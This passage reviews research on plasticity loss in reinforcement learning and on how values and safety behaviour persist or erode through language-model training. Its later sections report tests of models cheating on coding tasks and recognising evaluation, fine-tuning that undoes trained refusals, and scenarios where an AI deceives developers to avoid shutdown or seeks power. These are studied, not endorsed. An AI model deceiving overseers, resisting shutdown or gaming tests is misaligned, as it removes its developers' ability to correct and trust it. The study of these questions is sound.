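Some methods replace only the units that contribute almost nothing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* scores each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, usually 0.1. In a layer whose four units have average absolute outputs of 2.5, 1, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer average is 1, so only the last unit is dormant.

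The paper's remedy, ReDo, regularly checks every layer for dormant units, gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a unit that always output zero leaves the network's predictions unchanged. With a threshold of 0.1, ReDo also resets weakly active units, which changes the predictions slightly. The new incoming weights make a reset unit respond to observations again. Gradients then move its outgoing weights away from zero, and after that the incoming weights can learn too.

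Dormant units mostly stayed dormant in deep Q-networks playing Atari games, and removing them didn't lower the agents' scores. Changing targets seemed to be the main cause of dormancy. When a network learned to classify images with fixed labels, its share of dormant units fell over time. When the experimenters reshuffled the labels during training, the share jumped each time.

On 17 Atari games with one update per step, agents with ReDo scored higher than agents with resets or weight decay. ReDo also prevented the collapse that occurred in ordinary agents as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2. These runs lasted 10 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so they are weak evidence about very long training. Klein and colleagues add that ReDo helps Soft Actor-Critic less on simulated robots, and that other ways of restraining the weights work better than ReDo for PPO.

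Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation replaces units in the same way but chooses them differently. After every update, it estimates each unit's usefulness from its output and the size of its weights, then replaces a set percentage of the least useful units in each layer. A counter stops it from replacing the same units repeatedly. Klein and colleagues describe its results on small problems and robot control as promising, but it needs a lot of computation and memory because it tracks several quantities for every unit.

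Recycling units can delete what a network has learned about rare observations. Suppose a unit outputs 5 whenever the agent sees the key, which happens in 1% of observations, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.05, so in a layer with an average of 1 it counts as dormant. ReDo would replace it, and the network could lose part of what it had learned about the key.

### Copying the old network into a new one

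In distillation, a new network learns to reproduce an old network's outputs. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it in the imitation method mentioned in the previous section. They call the method ITER, and it repeats four steps:

1. Train the agent normally. Its networks are the teacher.
2. Create a student with the same design and new random weights.
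3. Train the student to match the teacher's action probabilities and value estimates on the data that the teacher is learning from.
4. Replace the teacher with the student.

Igl and colleagues wanted to repair poor generalisation rather than slow learning. They first showed the problem with image classifiers trained for 2,500 passes through their data. For the first 1,000 passes, they trained each classifier with too few images, wrong labels that they gradually corrected, or random label errors that changed on every pass. All the labels were correct for the last 1,500 passes. These classifiers fitted their training images almost as well as one trained only on clean data, but they did considerably worse on new images.

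They then trained students on the training images, using only these classifiers' answers as labels. On new images, the students were as accurate as a network trained on clean data throughout. The classifiers' answers on the training images were therefore good enough to learn from, and the damage was in the features the classifiers used to reach those answers.

Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse old features that are relevant but not ideal. They tested this by varying how useful the early training was. When the early features alone supported about 30% accuracy on the final task, they did little harm, but when they supported about 60%, final accuracy fell markedly. The networks with the least useful early training did well, so dead units or a general loss of flexibility probably didn't cause the drop. Partly useful early training may therefore do more lasting harm than useless early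 training.

In reinforcement learning, Igl and colleagues added ITER to PPO. In a game where the agent must cross one to four rooms to reach a goal, ITER improved performance, especially when there were more rooms. They also trained agents on 500 levels of each of six other games and tested them on new levels, where ITER raised the average score. In Climber, one of these games, it improved scores on new levels but not on the training levels.

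The student's fresh weights seem to matter. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a fresh network with one that had many dormant units, both trained to match the outputs of a well-performing agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the other got worse.

### Favouring recent experience

Sample Weight Decay changes which stored experience the network trains on, without directly modifying the network. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* to counter a gradient that fades as the replay buffer grows. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the buffer, so it gets only 1/k of the weight in the loss, or a thousandth after 1,000 episodes. If the network already fits the older episodes, they produce almost no gradient, and nearly all the learning signal comes from the newest one.

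This argument may overstate the problem in practice. To isolate the 1/k effect, Wu and colleagues leave out changes in the temporal-difference targets, which also produce gradients. And with Adam, a weaker gradient doesn't necessarily mean a smaller update.

Their remedy draws each stored sample with a probability proportional to

weight = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

With their usual settings for Soft Actor-Critic, T is 80,000 steps and the minimum weight w_min is 0.1. The agent then draws a 40,000-step-old sample half as often as a new one, and any sample more than 72,000 steps old a tenth as often. Kang and colleagues use a similar sampling rule.

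On humanoid-run, Sample Weight Decay raised the average score of Soft Actor-Critic with layer normalisation from 190 to 229 over five runs. Favouring old samples instead gave a lower score than uniform sampling and produced smaller gradients, as expected from the argument. Combining Sample Weight Decay with shrink-and-perturb worked better than either alone.

The improvement was largest (30%) with 5 updates per step, the highest replay ratio they tested. This conflicts with Korniak and colleagues' finding that favouring recent experience helped least when the agent replayed more. However, Korniak and colleagues tested lower replay ratios, and the new result comes from a single task.

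Two other weighting rules, which reduce the weight of older samples faster, scored 187 and 133, below uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues conclude that forgetting too aggressively destabilises learning. But the agent still scored about 230 with the original rule, T at only 20,000 steps and a minimum weight of 0.02, so fast forgetting alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores.

### General methods and a test with noise

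Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 remedies and concluded that general techniques from supervised learning often do better than ones designed to preserve plasticity in reinforcement learning. They recommend starting with layer normalisation or spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, and trying shrink-and-perturb if these aren't enough. Of six successful methods that combine several remedies, four include layer normalisation, three include full resets and two include a penalty on large weights.

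This finding is a pattern across studies, not a controlled comparison. Klein and colleagues say that researchers measure plasticity in too many different ways to compare methods systematically, and that nobody can yet predict which remedy will work on a new task.

The noise experiments by Bordne and Biedenkapp show how much the ranking can vary. They tested agents with resets, with layer normalisation, with both, and with neither. For each method, they reported results for the best of three replay ratios, using five seeds.

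Resets, layer normalisation and the two combined improved final scores only on the two harder tasks, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. The gains were largest on quadruped-run. On humanoid-walk, all four kinds of agent had similar final scores at the highest level of observation noise.

Averaged over the three tasks, resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise. Layer normalisation alone did worse than either. With resets alone, the critic's loss of plasticity nearly disappeared, but with layer normalisation added, the critic still lost some plasticity after every reset. Bordne and Biedenkapp found this surprising and did not identify the cause. With action noise, the agents with resets still did better than the ordinary ones, but resets with layer normalisation did better than resets alone.

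Under the highest observation noise on quadruped-run, the ordinary agent's value estimates diverged and the agent never recovered. Loss of plasticity alone usually caused a gradual decline. The conclusion that unstable value learning was the main failure in the hardest settings is based mostly on quadruped-run, since the value estimates on humanoid-walk didn't grow in the same way.

Their measure of plasticity is closer to revaluation than Lyle and colleagues' scrambled targets are, because the network starts from the values it has already learned and has to change them. They add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current predictions and measure what fraction of the resulting error the network can remove in a fixed number of steps. The offsets are still random, unlike the smooth change in values that an empty room would cause.

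### Revising the key's value

If loss of plasticity had cut the agent's effective step size from 0.1 to 0.01, the key's estimated value would take 230 empty trips to fall to a tenth of its old level. A remedy that fully restored the step size would reduce this to 22. But if the agent never went back to the room, the estimate would still be 0.81 even in a network with perfect plasticity, whether the remedy was layer normalisation, unit recycling or plasticity injection.

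Sample Weight Decay can also speed up revaluation by reducing the influence of stale data. The table shows the value a network would learn for the key from the previous section's 1,000,000-step buffer if the agent kept opening the door.

| Steps since the room was emptied | Uniform sampling | Minimum weight 0.1 | Minimum weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.648 | 0.489 | 0.222 |
| 400,000 | 0.486 | 0.367 | 0.166 |
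| 800,000 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.055 |

If another errand is worth 0.5, the agent would give up the key after about 383,000 steps with uniform sampling, 183,000 with a minimum weight of 0.1 and 27,000 with a minimum weight of 0.02. On humanoid-run, Wu and colleagues found almost the same score with either minimum weight, so the faster revision might not reduce performance much. None of these sampling schemes helps if the agent has stopped opening the door, because the room is still full in every stored opening.

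Distillation copies the old value into a network that has no training history. In the method of Igl and colleagues, the student has some opportunity to correct that value because it also learns from the rewards in the data, and the weight on imitating the teacher falls steadily to zero during distillation. Suppose the teacher values opening the door at 1, but the room is now empty. If imitation and reward count equally at first, the student's best compromise is 0.5. When imitation has fallen to a fifth of its initial weight, the best compromise is about 0.17, and at the end it is 0.

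This correction depends on the agent opening the door during distillation. Suppose the agent keeps seeing the key but always chooses another errand. If the student copies the teacher's value for every available action, it will value fetching the key at 0.81. Its fresh weights would let it revise that value quickly, but only if the agent opened the door again.

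## Values set early in language-model training

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous, varied body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses to a much smaller set of prompts. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses to favour the kind that people or other models rated higher. The last two stages together make up post-training.

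If early lessons are hard to revise, pretraining should leave tendencies that post-training can't remove. Researchers have found such tendencies, but a rigid network is only one possible cause. The later training might give a weak signal because its examples hardly conflict with what the model already does. The earlier data might also have more influence because there is much more of it. In the key maze, an agent could keep an old value because of a rigid network, missing experience or stale data. But the language models in these studies have no replay buffer, so earlier data can affect later training only through the weights.

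Each cause implies a different result. If the signal is weak, clearer data should change the model quickly. If volume matters, a tendency should last longer when more data supports it relative to the later data. If the network is rigid, even clear data should change it more slowly than it would change a model with less prior training.

### Learning Vietnamese after eight other languages

Researchers at the AI company Zyphra tested the plasticity of language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026). They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights excluding the embedding table, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language and repeated the cycle up to 48 times.

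The researchers used Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, as the probe task. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured its average error over that training, and discarded the copy. They reset the optimiser at the start of every language, so outdated running averages can't explain the results.

All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, but the larger ones took longer. The models with 5 million and 12 million weights began to decline right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million declined only after the seventh. Larger models also improved more before declining, because training on the other languages helped them learn Vietnamese. The average error fell by 0.5% in the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% in the largest.

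These changes are small, and the researchers also call the effect of plasticity loss relatively small. When they probed more often, the language a model had just trained on often masked that effect, since models learned Vietnamese better after English and worse after Japanese.

The percentages understate how much the speed of learning changed, because most of the average loss remains after the model has learned. Suppose the loss falls from 10 towards a floor of 2.5, covering 63% of the distance in the first 2% of the probe. The average loss is then about 2.65, and only 0.15 of it comes from the time spent learning. A 1% rise in the average could therefore mean that the model takes about 18% longer to learn. That is a real loss of plasticity, but much smaller than the tenfold slowing in the earlier examples with the key.

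The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks after which the harm from further training starts to exceed the benefit from related languages. Doubling P raises T by about 77%, so protection grows more slowly than model size. A model may lose some plasticity before T, and for a while afterwards it still learns Vietnamese faster than it did after one cycle.

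The three smallest models also eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switches between languages weren't necessary for the decline. The model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to become worse than at its first probe, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. No single internal measure explained the decline. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the model with 12 million weights lost more plasticity without any lasting rise in inactive units.

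The formula predicts that a model with 1 billion weights will start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both models are much larger than any in the study. The Zyphra researchers consider the predictions consistent with earlier results on fine-tuning, but those results seem to involve a different kind of damage.

### Overtrained models forget more easily

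Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning on a standard set of assistant responses, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a set of reasoning questions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A similar model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

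The saved copies came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in more than the amount of training. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they then added random noise to the weights, noise of the same size did more damage to models with longer pretraining. After fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate, models with longer pretraining had also forgotten more of what they had learned about ordinary text.

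They explain this with a simplified network that learns one feature at a time, from the most important to the least. If the feature has size σ, learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ². It also gives noise another place to do harm, which raises the loss after the noise by 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ the size of the noise. The net change is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d at 100 and γ at 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. A feature of size 3 still lowers the loss by 3 after noise is added, but one of size 1 raises it by 1. Long pretraining adds more and more small features, so beyond some point each addition makes the network perform worse under noise.

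Fine-tuning changed these networks too much, which is the opposite of rigidity. If an overtrained model stored the key's value, fine-tuning on something else would be more likely to destroy it. Several overtrained models also did worse on the fine-tuning task itself, which is some evidence that they had become less able to learn. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting but often left the model worse at the new task. However, when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on that task while its older skills suffered.

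### Stances after fine-tuning

Slower learning and greater forgetting don't show what happens to a model's values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) studies values through the stances that models take in their answers, such as supporting or opposing immigration. These stances are not instrumental values like the key's. The model didn't learn them as means to a reward that later disappeared, so there is no lost reward that should weaken them. Studies of stances can show whether an early tendency persists through later training, but they don't test revaluation.

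Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. They trained two sizes each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and put each question to every saved copy five times. The model GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

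Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the stances left by pretraining, even though pretraining used far more data. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on real conversations between people and a chatbot raised the probability that it would be neutral on immigration by 0.38, and this probability neared its peak within the first 9% of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a synthetic set of instructions hardly changed neutrality but raised support by 0.15. These changes matched the data, in which 72.3% of the relevant conversation examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant synthetic examples were supportive.

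Preference optimisation with two popular datasets usually changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets expressed nearly the same values and differed mainly in style, length and tone, so the data gave only a weak signal about stances. If the preferred response in 1,000 pairs about immigration were more supportive 520 times and less supportive 480 times, the net push towards support would come from only 40 pairs, and even a very plastic network's stance would barely change.

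To test this explanation, they built a dataset with a wide contrast in values. A model wrote one supporting and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and the researchers chose which side to mark as preferred. They used three preference optimisation methods. PPO trains the language model on rewards from a separate model of people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the response pairs without a reward model, and SimPO does the same but aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses. The table shows how much the probability of supporting immigration changed with an ordinary dataset and with one in which all the preferred responses were supportive.

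| Preference data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dataset | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Wide contrast, support preferred | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

Only DPO gained much from the wide contrast. The comparison is rough, since the two rows may start from different fine-tuned models, but it suggests that the weak signal isn't the full explanation. The ordinary datasets also had some effect. On climate change, support rose by 0.27 with SimPO and 0.20 with PPO, which is more than half the size of the largest change that fine-tuning made on immigration.

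PPO preserved the old stance for another reason. It maximises the reward minus a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The objective of Moskovitz and colleagues' simulated lever-presser has the same form. Suppose the fine-tuned model opposes immigration in 20% of its answers, and opposing now earns 1 more in reward than not opposing. The best policy then opposes in about 23% of answers with β at 5, 40% with β at 1, and 97% with β at 0.2. Bhatia and colleagues found that stances moved more when they lowered β, so the penalty accounts for at least part of the persistence.

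DPO also keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one. When the researchers marked the opposing responses as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way, and opposition didn't become its main stance. They attribute SimPO's smaller changes to its margin, because training nearly stops once the preferred response is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. But changing the margin made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

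None of these results needs a rigid network, and the researchers didn't vary the length of fine-tuning to look for one.

### Safety behaviour in Gemini and Olmo

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 post, reports that safety behaviour in Gemini models also seems to be in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and compared them with the released versions, which had been through further stages such as reinforcement learning.

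The tests measured how often the models made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones, recognised that they were being tested, or cheated on a programming task that required them to make code run faster. The evaluation also included 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The fine-tuned and released versions scored very similarly throughout.

If the later stages contained little safety training, the scores would be similar however plastic the network was, so similar scores don't show that this behaviour resisted training. One commenter suggested that Google DeepMind's safety training during reinforcement learning might be ineffective. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining. Scores for models without fine-tuning could settle this, but the post doesn't give any. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the result holds for other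 companies' models, and says it may change in future versions of Gemini.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) tracked the values that the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct expressed across its post-training. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, then fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model becoming less inclined to refuse requests.

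The researchers could partly predict the changes from the preference data without training the model on it. For each pair, they compared the network's internal activity on the preferred and rejected responses, and measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sun and colleagues caution that their method was probably detecting the change in refusals rather than changes in many separate values.

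So DPO can reverse part of what fine-tuning taught, even when its designers don't intend it to. The prediction may also explain why Olmo's values moved, while stances in Bhatia and colleagues' models mostly didn't under ordinary preference data. Olmo's data seems to have pushed consistently towards refusing less.

### Reverting to pretraining behaviour

Safety training can also wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this to the amount of pretraining data, which is usually far larger than the amount used for alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). They use the word elasticity for language models' tendencies to resist moving away from their pretraining behaviour and to return to it quickly under further training.

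Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. They consider a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and a still smaller set of new data. As the new data grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, and the two losses are related by

(size of pretraining set) × (its loss of fit) ≈ (size of alignment set) × (its loss of fit)

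up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the stiffer one stretches less under the same pull.

The calculation assumes that the model fits the combined data, with each set counting in proportion to its size, as in the table that averages all its returns. It doesn't require the network to be rigid. But developers train language models on one set after another, and the weights don't keep an exact average of everything. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in 10% of 1,000,000 pretraining examples and 90% of 10,000 alignment examples. A true average would leave it refusing about 11% of the time, so alignment would hardly work. But Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change behaviour within a small fraction of its steps.

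The experiments tested the two tendencies separately. To test resistance, the researchers divided one round of fine-tuning into three parts and saved a copy of the model after each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model returned to its earlier state more easily.

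To test the tendency to return, researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour (safe answers in one task, positive film reviews in another), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. The fall slowed once the scores were low. In other tests, the early fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

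The score of a learner with a fixed step size also falls faster when it starts further from its target, but it wouldn't end up below the score of a learner that started lower. Something else must therefore explain why the scores crossed, and elasticity is one candidate. However, the opposite training directly taught the models bad behaviour, so a model could end up unsafe because it had learned the new examples rather than because it had gone back to its pretraining. Ji and colleagues add that their theory depends on an assumption about how the data is distributed and that they haven't tested elasticity over the whole of pretraining and alignment.

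Values added by alignment training showed almost the opposite of entrenchment, because more good examples made the good behaviour easier to remove. If anything persists, it is the behaviour learned in pretraining.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoided the problem of harmful training data by fine-tuning two safety-trained models on harmless instructions. For each run, they chose 3,000 examples by the size of the gradient each example produced, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning.

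| Fine-tuning examples | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Fine-tuning on random examples made harmful requests several times more likely to succeed, even though no example asked the models to be unsafe. Bach and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 10 examples could compromise a model's safety. A small amount of later fine-tuning can evidently undo trained refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a network too rigid to change.

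The examples with the largest gradients also moved the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. The Qwen model ended closer to its pretrained version than to its safety-trained one, but the Llama model stayed much closer to its safety-trained version, even though its refusals had weakened.

Bach and colleagues found that many high-gradient examples asked for short answers, such as a category or a fact, while the safety-trained models tended to write long ones. A pretrained model may be closer to the short style, so some of the movement towards the pretrained model could come from a change of format. Their direct evidence on the gradients' direction is modest. Larger gradients pointed somewhat more towards the pretrained weights in the final layer, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but not in the middle layers. They call this analysis preliminary, and their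 remedy of leaving out the high-gradient examples doesn't depend on it.

### Putting values into pretraining

If behaviour learned in pretraining tends to come back, developers could try to teach the behaviour they want during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens and then on another 50 billion of higher-quality text. Some versions also trained on synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly. Another version trained on text with most discussion of AI removed.

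They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503, which had no matching documents, tested whether the training carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

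| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but an early tendency lasted through this post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with documents about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

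The timing of the documents mattered much less than their content. In one version, the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning, so the model saw about a tenth as many as a model that had seen such documents from the start. After post-training, the model with late documents chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect. If the model kept these tendencies because it had learned them early in training, while its network was still plastic, late documents should have worked much less well.

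The volume of data doesn't explain the persistence either. The late version saw about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and then about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, and most of the effect survived. A better explanation is that post-training rarely targeted the relevant behaviour. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training were mostly about misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous information, whereas their scenarios were about deception and seeking power.

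Bad behaviour learned early didn't persist in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. In later experiments, they found that some ways of adding such documents did cause lasting harm.

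The evidence is limited because the scenarios are multiple-choice questions, which small models can answer without being able to carry out the actions, and because each model came from a single run. Tice and colleagues report that the good tendencies survived further training on harmless tasks, unlike the refusals in Bach and colleagues' experiments. But the documents about aligned AI didn't protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly unsafe data. They also speculate, but didn't test, that starting post-training with good tendencies could make a model less likely to pick up a bad goal and then protect it, as in the crystallisation hypothesis that Carlsmith examines.

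*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) proposes building values into a model from its first training token. An existing language model would rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". Instead of reading *Moby Dick* as bare text, for example, the new model would read an account of someone sitting down to read it. Other texts would become conversations with a teacher or grandparent who passes on values along with facts. The material would progress from simple ideas to hard ethical dilemmas.

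The proposal includes no experiments. It predicts that if a model learns knowledge, skills and values together, the values will be hard to remove without damaging the rest. This depends more on the values sharing weights with the skills than on the values being learned first, and the results for documents added late in training in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest that learning values first may add little. Sharing weights also means that later training on a skill could change the values stored with it, as Carlsmith's brick-stacking altruist illustrates.

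Aydin and colleagues accept that such a model might not adapt easily to very different objectives. If the values were that hard to remove, developers would also struggle to correct mistakes in the ones they chose. Amaral and Aschheim's lock-in hypothesis predicts that more capable models will similarly resist steering. However, none of these studies measured whether the amount of retraining needed to reverse a value grows with the amount of training that instilled it.
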